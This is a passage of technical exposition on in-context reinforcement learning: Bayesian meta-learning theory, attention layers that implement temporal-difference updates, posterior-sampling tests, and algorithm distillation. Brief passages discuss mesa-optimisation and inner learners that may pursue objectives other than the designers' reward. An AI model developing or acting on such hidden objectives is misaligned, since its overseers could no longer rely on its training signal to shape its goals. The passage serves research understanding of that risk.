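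For the usual score, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually happened, the best possible prediction is

P(next | past) = Σ over θ of P(θ | past) × P(next | θ, past).

Each task implies its own prediction, and the posterior determines how much that prediction counts. Ortega and colleagues stress that the network never has to calculate this posterior. Among the training sequences that begin with a particular past, each task already appears in proportion to its posterior probability, just as generous machines appeared more often among the wins in the two-pull game. The network therefore needs only to fit the average of what comes next. They call this amortised inference, because training does the heavy computation in advance and the frozen network only has to apply the result.

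Coin tossing makes this concrete. Someone draws a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the network predicts each toss. After h heads in n tosses, the best probability for heads on the next toss is

(h + 1) / (n + 2).

Before the first toss this gives 1/2. After a single head it gives 2/3, and after three heads in four tosses it also gives 4/6 = 2/3, a little below the observed 3/4 because four tosses are weak evidence. The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so the counts of heads and tails are sufficient statistics. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 ways, but the prediction depends only on the number of heads, which has eleven possible values.

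Ortega and colleagues describe the best predictor as a state machine, a device that moves from one state to another with each input. Each state is a pair of counts, one for heads and one for tails. Heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same state, so a drawing of the machine looks like a lattice. They then trained a network with 20 LSTM cells on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory along the two directions in which it varied most. The plot also looked like a lattice, and the predictions changed across it in much the same way. The weights determine how the network moves through the lattice, and the network's current position holds what it has learned about the coin.

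### From predictions to actions

Actions complicate the theory, because an agent's choices determine what it observes, and nobody can tell it during training which choice was best. Ortega and colleagues distinguish two cases. If the network learns to predict the right action at each step, as supplied by an expert who knows the hidden task, the result is Thompson sampling. If the network instead learns from reward, the target is the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises total reward over the whole game and so accounts for how useful an observation will be later.

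This fits what happened in the game with eleven arms. An expert who already knows the target's location never pulls the arm that reveals it, so a network that copies the expert has no incentive to pull it. Training on reward provides that incentive, because knowing the target's location helps the network earn more reward.

Learning from reward is also harder. The network's early games show what an action is worth when poor play follows it, so the outer learner has to improve the policy and re-estimate the value of each action at the same time. Ortega and colleagues handle this by starting with nearly random actions and gradually making the network's choices less random. A network that settled on certain actions too soon would never learn what the others could lead to.

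### Nobody has to design the family of tasks

The theory also claims that a single, unbroken stream of data can have the same effect. A predictor with finitely many memory states that learns from an endless stream must return to at least one of those states again and again. If we cut the stream at each return to that state, every piece begins with the predictor in the same state, as if its memory had been reset, while the source of the data may be in a different state each time. The pieces therefore look like separate tasks, and the source's state at the start of each piece acts as the hidden θ. Training on a long enough stretch of the stream thus amounts to training on a family of tasks, even though nobody designed them.

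Ortega and colleagues call this spontaneous meta-learning. They consider it a safety concern because the people training the network cannot easily control what it learns to learn. The argument shows only that the conditions for a second learner are present, not how good that learner would be, and the assumption of an "endless" stream is generous. Still, the argument makes cases like DeepMind's maze agent less surprising. That agent developed an inner learner in a project about navigation.

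### Does a trained network match the Bayes-optimal agent?

A lattice that looks right is a weak test, and the theory describes the best possible network, which training might never reach. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) addressed both problems in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, where they trained ten networks on each of fourteen tasks with known optimal strategies. In ten of the tasks, the network predicted coin tosses, draws from three categories, or numbers from two kinds of continuous distribution. The other four were two-armed bandits. Each game lasted 20 steps.

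The researchers first compared the networks' behaviour with that of optimal agents. For prediction, they measured how far the network's probabilities were from the optimal ones at each step. For bandits, they compared rewards, because several different choices can be equally good. The trained networks were practically indistinguishable from the optimal agents on these measures. Networks with different starting weights behaved differently early in training but ended up behaving in nearly the same way, and they still did well when the games were extended to 30 steps. The optimal agent in the bandit games used the Gittins index, which is only approximately Bayes-optimal for games this short.

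Two agents can behave alike and still work differently, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' internal states, using the idea of simulation from theoretical computer science. One machine simulates another if there is a consistent way to translate each state of the second into a state of the first, so that both respond to any input in the same way. For the coin predictor, this means translating the network's activations into counts of heads and tails, or the counts into activations.

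For the test, the researchers fed the same inputs to the trained network and the optimal agent and recorded their states. The network's state had 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandits, so they reduced it to the two to four directions in which it varied most, matching the size of the optimal agent's state. They then trained a small network to translate between the reduced state and the optimal agent's state. On new games, they measured how accurate the translated states were and whether an agent placed in a translated state gave the right output.

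Translating the network's activations into the optimal agent's counts gave the right counts, and the optimal agent, starting from them, produced nearly the same outputs as the network. Translating in the other direction was less reliable. Setting the network's activations to match the optimal agent's counts sometimes produced outputs that were noticeably off.

Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the network stores more than it needs. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, but the network may store them as different activations, and a translation from counts to states can't produce two different states from the same counts. Training doesn't penalise the network for keeping useless detail. The method may also contribute, because the researchers set all the remaining directions of the network's state to their average values, and those directions may have mattered.

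The states of untrained networks often translated into the optimal agent's counts about as well as those of trained networks, especially in the bandit tasks. A large recurrent network with random weights ends up in a different state after almost every history, and a flexible enough translator can recover the counts from that state. So finding sufficient statistics in a network's activations does not show that it learned to compute them. The outputs are better evidence of learning, because an untrained network has the information but doesn't use it to choose actions.

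The results support the theory well for small problems with known solutions, where the network is big enough and training runs to completion. Mikulik and colleagues note that one or both of these assumptions may fail in more complex tasks. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) still build a psychology research programme on the result in *Meta-learned models of cognition*, using trained learners of this kind as models of human thinking.

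### The inner learner does not learn like the outer one

If the inner learner approximates Bayesian inference, it should also learn differently from the gradient-based training that produced it. Rabinowitz (2019) tested this in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* by comparing the order in which the two kinds of learner pick up the parts of a problem.

His simplest problem was to learn a linear function from examples. A linear function stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions. An ordinary network that trains on one such function by gradient descent learns the directions with the most stretch first and those with less stretch much later. The network took about nine times as long to learn a direction with one-fiftieth of the stretch.

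He then trained LSTMs on a new linear function in every 20-step episode and froze their weights. The frozen LSTMs learned a new function with roughly a thousandth of the examples the ordinary network needed. They learned all the directions at about the same rate, and a direction fifty times weaker took only 1.05 times as long. Exact Bayesian inference on the same problem showed the same pattern.

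To test whether the LSTM design caused the difference, Rabinowitz trained the same kind of LSTM on a single function that never changed. It learned slowly, through its weights, and picked up the strong directions first like any other network, so the difference had come from the variety of tasks.

The contrast held for curves made of five waves of different frequencies. The ordinary network took 6.4 times as long to learn the fastest wave as the slowest, while the frozen network took 1.5 times as long. The contrast also held in a third set of experiments, on bandits whose best arm depends on a visible cue.

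The frozen network's fast learning worked less well on tasks unlike those in training. When a linear function stretched its inputs more than almost any function in training, the network underestimated the stretch, and the error grew with the stretch. In the wave problem, Rabinowitz trained another network only on curves made of the three fastest waves, then gave it curves that also contained slower ones. It did not fit the slow waves at all, however many points it was given, whereas gradient descent would have learned the slow waves first. A Bayesian learner can never learn a hypothesis to which its prior gives zero probability, and here the training tasks had supplied the prior.

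This is good evidence that training does not simply copy the outer learner into the network. The inner learner is a narrower thing, fast on the kind of problem it grew up with and sometimes helpless elsewhere. It also means that studies of how neural networks learn during training may be a poor guide to how a trained network will learn in use. (Its own construction is more conventional. Mikulik and colleagues saw their networks master different parts of the episode at different points in training, much as an ordinary network masters a problem piece by piece.)

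### Why doesn't the outer learner do the work itself?

Scholl's post led AI safety researchers to discuss why training would build a second reinforcement learning algorithm inside the network, which the theory doesn't fully explain. This seems wasteful, because the systems already had an outer algorithm that could in principle have kept adjusting the weights to suit each new machine.

Sparse outer reward, one suggested explanation, can't account for the bandit results, because reward arrived after every pull. The networks also could not play without reward as an input, which we would not expect if they had their own reward signal. Sparse reward may still produce a second learner in long tasks, where an inner learner that generated its own, more frequent signals of success could make faster progress. This would matter a great deal for safety, since the network would then be optimising for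 something other than the reward its designers chose.

Another suggestion, which is closer to the truth, was that the outer learner is too slow or can't adjust its speed to the situation. The outer learner makes tiny changes because a single set of weights has to work for thousands of machines, and large changes after each pull would damage what it had learned from the others. Raising its learning rate would not solve this. The right rate also varied from game to game in the restless bandits.

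Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed to the timing of weight updates. The outer learner can change the weights in response to an action only after the network has taken it and received the reward. Often it updates them only at the end of the episode. If acting well during the episode requires learning, the network has to do that learning itself.

Another participant objected that an outer learner can update the weights after every step. Anything the network remembers from one step affects its behaviour only at the next, and by then a weight update could have made the same change. The objector expected an inner learner to appear even with updates this frequent. Hubinger's argument applies to work that has to happen within one step, such as a language model inferring from a prompt what its user wants. For a bandit player, which has time for an update between pulls, the objection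 seems right. Delayed updates make an inner learner more useful in practice, but one would still be needed if the weights were updated after every step.

The same participant argued more convincingly that gradient steps are a poor way to keep track of events within an episode. A network without memory could store its record of wins and losses only in its weights. But a gradient step moves the weights slightly in whichever direction improves the last result, which won't necessarily update the record correctly. Activations aren't restricted to such steps, so training can arrange them so that a single input takes the network directly from any record to the correct new one.

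The coin predictor shows how much this matters. If p is the current best prediction after n tosses, and x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the formula above is equivalent to the update

p ← p + (x − p) / (n + 3).

This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate that shrinks as evidence builds up. The first toss moves the prediction a third of the way towards the result, and the eleventh moves it one thirteenth of the way. An outer learner with a fixed learning rate can't make both updates, but a network that keeps the toss count n in its activations can. Hochreiter and colleagues had seen a signal that shrank in roughly this way inside one of their networks.

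A further argument in the discussion was that specialised algorithms are more efficient than general ones. The outer learner has to work on almost any problem, while the inner one can rely on whatever its training tasks have in common. On the bandits with linked arms, for example, the networks exploited a link that standard UCB ignores. The failure of Rabinowitz's network on slow waves shows the drawback of this specialisation.

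### When no inner learner forms

The theory also predicts when training should not produce a learner, and some of these predictions have support from experiments.

A network needs enough memory to use the history. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced their LSTMs with networks that saw only a fixed number of recent steps, short windows severely reduced performance. Extending the window to the whole game restored nearly all of the lost performance on some tasks, but on others the results levelled off below the LSTM's. Even a network that sees the whole history may therefore struggle to summarise it usefully.

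If every training task is the same, the agent has nothing to find out. Rabinowitz's LSTM trained on a single function stored the answer in its weights, even though it had memory and plenty of training. There is also nothing useful to find out if tasks differ only in ways that don't affect what the agent should do. Suppose the unknown arm in the two-pull game always has a payoff rate between 0.6 and 0.9. It then always beats the safe arm, so the best policy is to pull it twice and ignore the result of the first pull. Even with the original range of payoff rates, exploring would be a mistake if the safe arm paid 0.56 or more, because the game is so short.

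*The Curse of Zero Task Diversity* (Miranda, Wang and Koyejo, 2021) reports a similar effect in systems whose weights change at test time. When the tasks had almost no diversity, a method that trains a network to adapt rapidly was equivalent to ordinary transfer learning, which reuses a network trained on other data. This is only an analogy for frozen networks, but the reason may be the same.

Training on a handful of different tasks produces something that adapts, but it may only be doing task location, which means working out which of the training tasks it faces. If all the training coins land heads either 25% or 75% of the time, the Bayes-optimal predictor works out which kind it has and never predicts heads with a probability above 0.75. After a new coin lands heads 90 times in 100, it still predicts 0.75, while a predictor trained on the full range of coins would predict 91/102, or about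 0.89. Both are optimal for their own training tasks and improve with frozen weights, but only the second can learn about a new kind of coin.

Variety can also cause trouble if the tasks share too little structure. The coin predictor needs only eleven states after ten tosses because order is irrelevant. If every order required a different response, it would need 1,024. Ortega and colleagues give this as the worst case, in which the number of responses to learn grows exponentially with the length of the game.

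Finally, training may fail to produce a learner even when a learner is the best solution. In the two-pull game, exploring earns only 0.008 more on average than playing safe, while the total varies from game to game with a standard deviation of about 0.65. An outer learner would need some 6,000 games before the uncertainty in its average was as small as the gain. Early in training, the network does not yet respond to payouts, so it cannot use the result of the first pull, and trying the unknown arm just lowers its average total by 0.05. Reward training therefore discourages exploration until the network can use the results, which it can learn to do only by exploring. The bonus for random choices that Wang and colleagues used early in training helps because it keeps the network trying both arms.

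Botvinick's claim that a second learner inevitably emerges under his three conditions is too strong for any single training run. Most networks still failed on Harlow's task even though all three conditions held, and some may have failed only because of the task's visual demands.

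## Which learning algorithm does a frozen transformer run?

The Bayesian theory describes what a well-trained inner learner should output, but not how it computes that output. Researchers have worked out the exact steps for simplified transformers, where they can write down what each layer computes, compare it with a textbook algorithm, and check whether training produces the same weights. The best-understood case is policy evaluation, where the network uses temporal-difference (TD) learning to estimate the value of each state under a fixed policy.

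### Temporal-difference learning

TD keeps an estimate V of each state's value. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, it updates the estimate for s:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here α is the step size and γ the discount factor. This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, except that the target includes the estimated value of the next state as well as the reward. The quantity in brackets is the TD error.

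Suppose state A always leads to state B with no reward, and leaving B gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 0.9 for A and 1 for B. Both estimates start at zero, α is 0.5, and each update changes both estimates at once, using their old values. The first update raises B's estimate to 0.5, halfway to 1, but leaves A's at zero because B's old estimate was zero. In the second, A's target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so A's estimate moves halfway there, to 0.225, and B's rises to 0.75.

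| Updates | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.890 | 0.999 |

The main alternative, Monte Carlo, waits until the episode ends, then moves each estimate towards the discounted reward that followed. It would raise the estimate for A to 0.45 in the first update. TD is slower here, but it can update its estimates after every step.

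With many states, a table becomes impractical. The usual solution is to describe each state by a short list of numbers, its features φ(s), and to estimate its value as w · φ(s), the sum of the features multiplied by a list of coefficients w. (Textbooks call these weights too, but they are separate from the network's weights.) Given n recorded transitions, batch TD updates the coefficients using all of them at once:

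w ← w + (α/n) Σ [ r + γ w · φ(s′) − w · φ(s) ] φ(s)

If A has features (1, 0) and B has (0, 1), then w is the table of two values. With two transitions and α = 1, α/n is the step size of 0.5 used above.

### How one layer of attention performs one update

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, found weights that make each layer of a transformer perform exactly one such update. (The lead author is not the Wang of the DeepMind experiments.) The input has one column for each recorded transition and a final column for the state whose value the network should estimate, called the query. For the two-state example with A as the query, it looks like this:

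| | Transition from A | Transition from B | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| State's features | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Next state's features × 0.9 | (0, 0.9) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Bottom entry | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom entry starts as the reward. The next state after B is the end of the episode, so its features are zero.

An attention layer updates each column by adding a weighted mixture of the transition columns. The weight matrix Q determines the score each transition gets for each column, and the weight matrix P determines which part of the transition the layer passes on. An ordinary transformer then applies softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The construction instead uses the raw scores, which can be negative, an approach called linear attention.

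In the construction, P passes on only the bottom entry, so the features never change. Q gives transition i this score for column j:

score(i, j) = φ(i) · [ γφ′(j) − φ(j) ]

where φ′(j) stands for the features of the next state in column j. In the example, the score is −1 if i starts in the same state as j, 0.9 if i starts in the state that j leads to, and 0 otherwise. Writing y for the bottom entries, the layer computes

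y(j) ← y(j) + (1/n) Σᵢ y(i) × score(i, j).

In the first layer, the entry for A receives 0.9 × 1 from B and −1 × 0 from itself. Half of that total is added to the entry, which rises from 0 to 0.45. The entry for B receives −1 × 1 from itself and falls from 1 to 0.5. The query receives −1 × 0 from A and stays at 0. In the second layer, the query receives −1 × 0.45 from A, and half of this takes it to −0.225. The network reverses the sign and outputs 0.225, the same value that TD gave A after two updates. A separate run with B as the query gives the last column below.

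| | Entry for A | Entry for B | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| After layer 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.225 | −0.75 |

The entries for A and B start as rewards and become TD errors. After the first layer, for example, B's estimated value is 0.5, so the error at A is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. The network carries the errors forward and keeps a running estimate for the query alone, without ever storing the coefficients w.

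Wang and colleagues prove that this works for any features and any recorded transitions, so a network with L such layers performs exactly L updates. A longer context gives each update more data but does not add updates. In the example, a two-layer network estimates the value of A as 0.225 instead of the true 0.9, however many times its context repeats the same two transitions.

The researchers also ran a 15-layer network with weights of this kind on 300 random tasks, each with five to ten states. The tasks differed in their states, rewards and policies, but the weights stayed fixed. The network's average error still fell as the context grew.

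### What the trained networks learned

A construction shows that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, the researchers trained a three-layer network in which all layers shared the same two matrices. Each state had four features, so each matrix was nine by nine and the network had 162 weights. All of them started at random values, and training could change any of them.

The training tasks were random versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem. Each chain had ten states in a row, and the agent moved forward one or two states at a time until it reached the end, then jumped back to a random state. Each task had its own transition probabilities, rewards and features. The network received 30 transitions and had to estimate the value of another state. The outer learning algorithm was also TD. It compared the network's estimate for one state with the next reward plus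 the discounted estimate for the following state, and adjusted the weights to reduce the difference. It made 320 such updates on each of 4,000 tasks. This procedure did not require the layers themselves to perform TD.

Averaged over 30 runs, the learned matrices closely matched the construction. In P, only the bottom-right entry was far from zero. In Q, the diagonal was close to −1 in the block that multiplies the state's features and close to +1 in the block for the next state's features, and the other entries were near zero. The researchers rescaled both matrices before comparing them, because scale only affects TD's step size, so the comparison confirms the algorithm but not a particular step size.

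The match held for networks with two and four layers and also, with some noise, when the tasks came from a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart. A one-layer network learned a simpler version without the next-state block. The omission doesn't change its answer, because the query column has no next state and no later layer uses the updated errors.

The researchers also proved that the same architecture can run other algorithms, including residual gradient, which reduces a TD error by adjusting the next state's estimate as well as the current one. Training still produced TD, which usually works better in practice. But TD did not emerge when the transition probabilities or the features were the same in every task. This fits the earlier finding that an inner learner forms only when tasks vary enough to make one useful.

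The evidence is weaker for networks closer to real transformers. When each layer had its own weights, the first layer resembled the construction, but the next-state block faded in deeper layers. The fading is harmless in the last layer, for the same reason as in the one-layer network. The network's estimates remained close to those of batch TD, and the researchers suggest that the layers divide the work. With softmax attention, they compared behaviour instead of matrix entries. The estimates were again close to TD's, but they responded differently to small changes in the query's features unless the true values were a linear function of the features.

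We also can't assume that recurrent agents use the same algorithm. TD multiplies an error by a state's features, which attention can do because it multiplies columns together. Wang and colleagues show that a purely linear recurrent network can't do this, because it only adds up its inputs. Their argument doesn't rule out TD in the DeepMind bandit player, which is an LSTM and has gates that multiply signals.

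### Is training bound to find these weights?

Showing that a transformer can represent an algorithm is the easiest step. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, constructed transformers that run Thompson sampling and versions of UCB, but Wang and colleagues point out that these constructions are very complicated and that nobody has shown training can produce them. A stronger result would show that the weights implementing the algorithm are a minimum of the training loss, so that training would not move away from them. Training might still never reach those weights, and only a proof of convergence would rule that out.

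For TD, the 2024 paper proves the first of these and gives experimental evidence for the last. It also has a partial result about training in between. In a one-layer network, once training enters a certain set of weights, on average it stays there. The set includes weights that run TD but also others, and the proof does not show that training enters it.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues extended the analysis to deep networks whose layers share their weights. Their simplified input lists every state once, together with the average features of the state that follows. With the TD weights, each layer then multiplies the error by at most the discount factor γ, so the error approaches zero as layers are added. At γ = 0.9, thirty layers reduce it to at most about 4% of the largest true value.

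They then proved that, in this limit, the TD weights are a global minimum of a training loss, defined as the size of the average change that the outer learner would make to the weights. This loss can't be negative, so any weights that make it zero are a global minimum. The proof multiplies the average TD error of the network's output, which shrinks exponentially with depth, by the sensitivity of the output to the weights, which grows only about as fast as the square of the depth. The product therefore goes to zero as depth increases.

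This is weaker than "global minimum" suggests. A loss of zero here means that training wouldn't change the weights on average, not that the predictions are good. If both matrices were all zeros, the average change would be zero too, because neither matrix has any effect while the other is zero. The proof excludes this case by fixing one entry of P at 1. It doesn't show that the TD weights are the only minimum or that training reaches them.

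The experiments in the same paper are more persuasive. The researchers trained 30-layer networks on 20,000 tasks, using TD as the outer learner in some runs and Monte Carlo in others. Both produced the TD weights, with some noise, and the proof also covers both. A network trained by Monte Carlo on full returns still learned to do TD internally, which is further evidence that the inner learner isn't a copy of the outer one. However, the architecture offers few alternatives, because it repeats one simple operation, and repeated TD updates are a good way to estimate values with that operation.

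### From estimating values to choosing actions

Policy evaluation doesn't involve any choices. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, extend the approach to control, starting with SARSA. This algorithm applies TD to pairs of states and actions:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

Here q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s, and a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. An agent that mostly chooses the action with the highest q but sometimes explores can improve its policy as its estimates improve. Liang and Lai also cover actor-critic, the kind of algorithm that trained the DeepMind bandit player. In their version, the TD error adjusts both the policy and the value estimate.

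One layer of linear attention can provably perform either update exactly. Its input contains the current coefficients and the recorded transitions, and its output is the updated coefficients. A separate program then uses these to choose actions, collects new transitions and runs the network again. The bandit players of 2016 did all of this within their own activations, including exploring and carrying results from one round to the next.

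The training also differs, in that a teacher calculates the correct SARSA or actor-critic update and the outer learner reduces the squared distance between that update and the network's output. The correct weights are a minimum because they bring this loss to zero. The new result is that training converges to them exponentially fast if it starts close enough. Liang and Lai believe this is the first convergence guarantee for in-context reinforcement learning.

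The guarantee covers an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps and an exact average loss. Certain blocks of the matrices have to start at zero. The tasks must be varied enough to reveal an error in any relevant weight, and errors in the two matrices must not cancel out. Liang and Lai argue that random tasks generally meet these conditions, and their networks learned the predicted weights in experiments on small random MDPs. But the proof doesn't show that training succeeds from an arbitrary random start. It also can't explain why an agent would develop SARSA from reward alone, because the teacher already used SARSA.

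### Generated steps instead of layers

A network with a fixed number of layers can only do a fixed number of updates, which is a serious limit. Chain of thought offers a way around it. In language models, chain of thought means generating intermediate steps before the final answer, and each step can use the ones before it. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer version for policy evaluation.

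Each generated column contains the latest coefficients w. The layer reads the original transitions and the last column, performs one batch TD update, and adds the result as a new column. With this single layer, two steps on the example above would again give 0.225 for A, and ten would give 0.890.

With a suitable step size and enough data, the bound on the error falls by a constant factor with each step until it reaches a floor that depends on the length of the context. More steps make better use of the data but can't make up for missing data. If leaving B gave a reward of 1 only half the time, and the context contained just one visit to B, on which the reward was 1, further steps would bring the estimate for B closer to 1 rather than to the true value of 0.5.

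Xie and colleagues also prove that these weights are a global minimum of a pretraining loss based on TD. They report that training finds these weights in controlled experiments, but they don't prove that it must find them. The steps here are lists of coefficients in a fixed place in the input, so the theorem doesn't show that a language model's written reasoning works this way.

All four results depend on strong simplifications:

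| Work | Network in the proofs | Tasks and input | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Linear attention; one layer for the result about training | Value estimates from sampled transitions | TD error |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Linear attention, shared layers, infinite depth | Value estimates; input lists every state and its average successor | TD error or full return |
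| Liang and Lai | One layer of linear attention | Control; input includes current coefficients | Exact update from a teacher |
| Xie and colleagues | One layer of linear attention, run repeatedly | Value estimates; input includes current coefficients | Loss based on TD |

Three of the four also come from overlapping teams at the University of Virginia. That doesn't weaken the mathematics, but independent groups have done little to test whether the same weights appear in larger networks.

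### Does the network sample from a posterior instead?

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) offers a rival account, in which a transformer trained to make decisions behaves like Thompson sampling. Lee, Xie and colleagues trained the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) on records of actions and rewards from many tasks, each labelled with the best action for its task.

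Ortega and colleagues had already shown that a network trained to copy an expert who knows the hidden task learns Thompson sampling. In the earlier example where arm B had a 24% chance of being the better arm, the network would learn to choose B with 24% probability. Lee and colleagues proved a version of this result for transformers, assuming a sufficiently expressive network and unlimited data.

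TD is a procedure and posterior sampling is a pattern of behaviour, and the two accounts concern networks with different training. But they can't both be right about the same bandit player, because how often posterior sampling explores depends on how uncertain each value is, and plain TD keeps only a single estimate of each value, with no record of its uncertainty.

*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, October 2026) tested the account on networks with realistic amounts of training. The paper derived two conditions that any posterior sampler must meet in these bandit problems.

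One is that the network's choice should depend only on the sufficient statistics, so two records with the same number of pulls and the same total reward for each arm should produce identical action probabilities. The researchers changed records while preserving these totals, either by sorting the entries from lowest to highest reward or by replacing each arm's rewards with their average plus noise that cancels out.

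The other condition is that the network's probabilities should not drift on average, if the future follows its own predictions. The coin predictor from the previous section meets this condition. After one head, it predicts another head with probability 2/3. If that head comes, its next prediction is 3/4, and otherwise it is 1/2. The average of these, weighted by its own prediction, is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as its original prediction. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. For a bandit player, the test is to let the network generate many possible futures and check whether its average action probabilities stay the same.

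DPT predicts only actions, so it can't generate futures that include rewards. Chen and colleagues therefore built two variants. DPT′ predicts the best action and its reward, while GDPT predicts the next action and reward in an expert player's record. They tested the models on three kinds of bandit, with rewards that were continuous, all-or-nothing, or dependent on known features of the arms. Each test of sufficient statistics used 5,000 tasks, and each martingale test used 5,000 futures generated from one starting record.

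DPT failed all 56 tests of sufficient statistics, with p-values from 0.0002 down to less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the condition held on average. Both variants also failed all of their tests of sufficient statistics. In the martingale tests, DPT′ failed all 80 and GDPT failed 78, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094 on the other two.

The models' sensitivity to the order of the record explains only part of this. When the researchers redesigned DPT and DPT′ so that order could not affect them, the models passed the sorting test automatically, but they still failed when the rewards were replaced, and DPT′ still failed the martingale tests.

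These results rule out exact posterior sampling in the tested models, but they don't show how far the models are from it, because with 5,000 samples even a small difference can give a tiny p-value. The altered records are also unusual. A record with every loss before every win would almost never occur in training, so the network had little opportunity to learn the right response. The martingale result for DPT′ has a further problem, because DPT′ learns the rewards of arms that turned out to be best, which are higher than those arms' rewards in general. Its generated futures may therefore be too optimistic even if its action choices are perfectly Bayesian. GDPT avoids this, so its failures are better evidence.

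GDPT also played almost as well as Thompson sampling on the bandits with continuous rewards, so good play is not evidence that a network samples from a posterior. Similarly, the low regret of the 2016 networks did not show which algorithm they ran. Thompson sampling may still be a useful approximation of what these models do, just as Bayes-optimal agents closely approximated the small recurrent networks that Mikulik and colleagues studied.

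### Gradient descent as "mesa-optimization"

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) found a learning algorithm inside transformers that only make predictions. In *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, they call it a mesa-optimization algorithm, using a term from AI safety. They trained the transformers to predict the next vector in a sequence. In the simplest task, each vector was the previous one multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus some noise, and every sequence had a new matrix.

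The trained networks appeared to learn the hidden matrix by gradient descent while they ran. Early processing paired each vector with the one before it. Later layers then behaved as if they were adjusting an estimated matrix W to reduce

L(W) = ½ Σ ‖ s(i+1) − W s(i) ‖²

where s(i) is the i-th vector and the sum covers the pairs seen so far. The researchers call this mesa-optimization, which they define as a learned process that constructs an objective inside the network and then solves it by optimisation.

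That objective is a prediction loss on the context. It measures how badly a candidate matrix would have predicted the vectors the network has already received. The outer learner minimises the same kind of error on the next vector, averaged over many sequences. The inner objective therefore closely resembles the outer one, and concerns only the accuracy of a temporary model. The network takes no actions, and the objective does not rank possible states of the world.

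The networks that run TD fit this description less well. When TD updates the estimate for one state, it treats the next state's estimate as fixed, although both depend on the same coefficients. As a result, it moves towards a point where the average update is zero, rather than following the gradient of its own squared error as gradient descent would.

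## Do larger agents and language models learn by trial and error with frozen weights?

The transformers that learned TD were small enough for researchers to work out the algorithm from their weights. Nobody can do that with a large agent or a language model, so most of the evidence about these systems comes from their behaviour. A frozen network that gets better at an unfamiliar problem may have learned something new, or may have recognised a problem it could already solve.

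### A transformer that imitates learners

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer at DeepMind to imitate agents that were still learning. They began with ordinary reinforcement learning agents, each of which learned a single task from scratch by changing its weights. They saved everything each agent observed, did and earned, from its clumsy first episodes to its nearly perfect last ones. The transformer then trained on stretches of these histories and learned to predict the agent's next action. Training minimised

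− Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where h is the history so far, o the current observation and a the action the agent actually took. The sum covers all tasks and steps.

The source agents kept improving, so an action late in a stretch usually comes from a slightly better policy than the actions before it. To predict that action, the transformer has to infer from the history how good the agent already is and what a slightly better agent would do. When the transformer acts on its own predictions and adds the results to its context, each improvement can become the starting point for the next. The method is called algorithm distillation because it is meant to compress a whole learning algorithm into one set of frozen weights.

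In most of the tests, the agent had to find something invisible. In Dark Room, the agent moves around a nine-by-nine grid, and its only observation is its own coordinates. It gets a reward of 1 when it reaches a hidden goal, and after 20 steps it starts again from the centre. The goal stays in the same place for the whole task. Key-to-Door hides both a key and a door, which gives 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks, fewer than 2,000 of which appeared in training. In Watermaze, the agent receives pixel images of a three-dimensional maze and has to find a hidden platform.

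The transformer started each new task with an empty context and improved from episode to episode in all of these environments. On the grids, it eventually matched an RL² network trained on a billion steps of its own experience, and in the maze it came within 13%. An otherwise identical transformer trained only on expert play failed to learn in most of the environments. The transformer began to improve within a task when its context was long enough to hold about one episode, and it needed a context of two to four episodes to learn nearly optimally.

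The transformer also needed less experience than the agents it imitated. Laskin and colleagues attribute this to the source algorithms, which spread their experience over as many as 100 parallel copies of the agent, while the transformer learned from the history of one copy at a time. They got a similar effect with a single-copy source agent by keeping only every tenth episode of its history, which made the improvement between neighbouring episodes larger. The source agents still reached slightly higher final scores.

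### Is it learning, or just going back to the same place?

The AI safety researcher Sam Marks was at first shocked by these results because they looked like strong evidence of a mesa-optimiser. In *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Marks explains why they were less impressive on a closer reading. The 81 tasks in Dark Room differ only in the position of the goal, so one successful episode in the context is enough to show where the goal is. A network could therefore do well without any general method for balancing exploration and exploitation, by returning to wherever the reward was in an earlier successful episode and wandering about if there wasn't one.

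Marks's rule also explains why the transformer trained on experts failed. Every episode in its training data ended in success, so nothing in training taught it to respond differently to success and failure. In a new task, it probably picks a familiar goal position and keeps walking there, whether or not it gets a reward.

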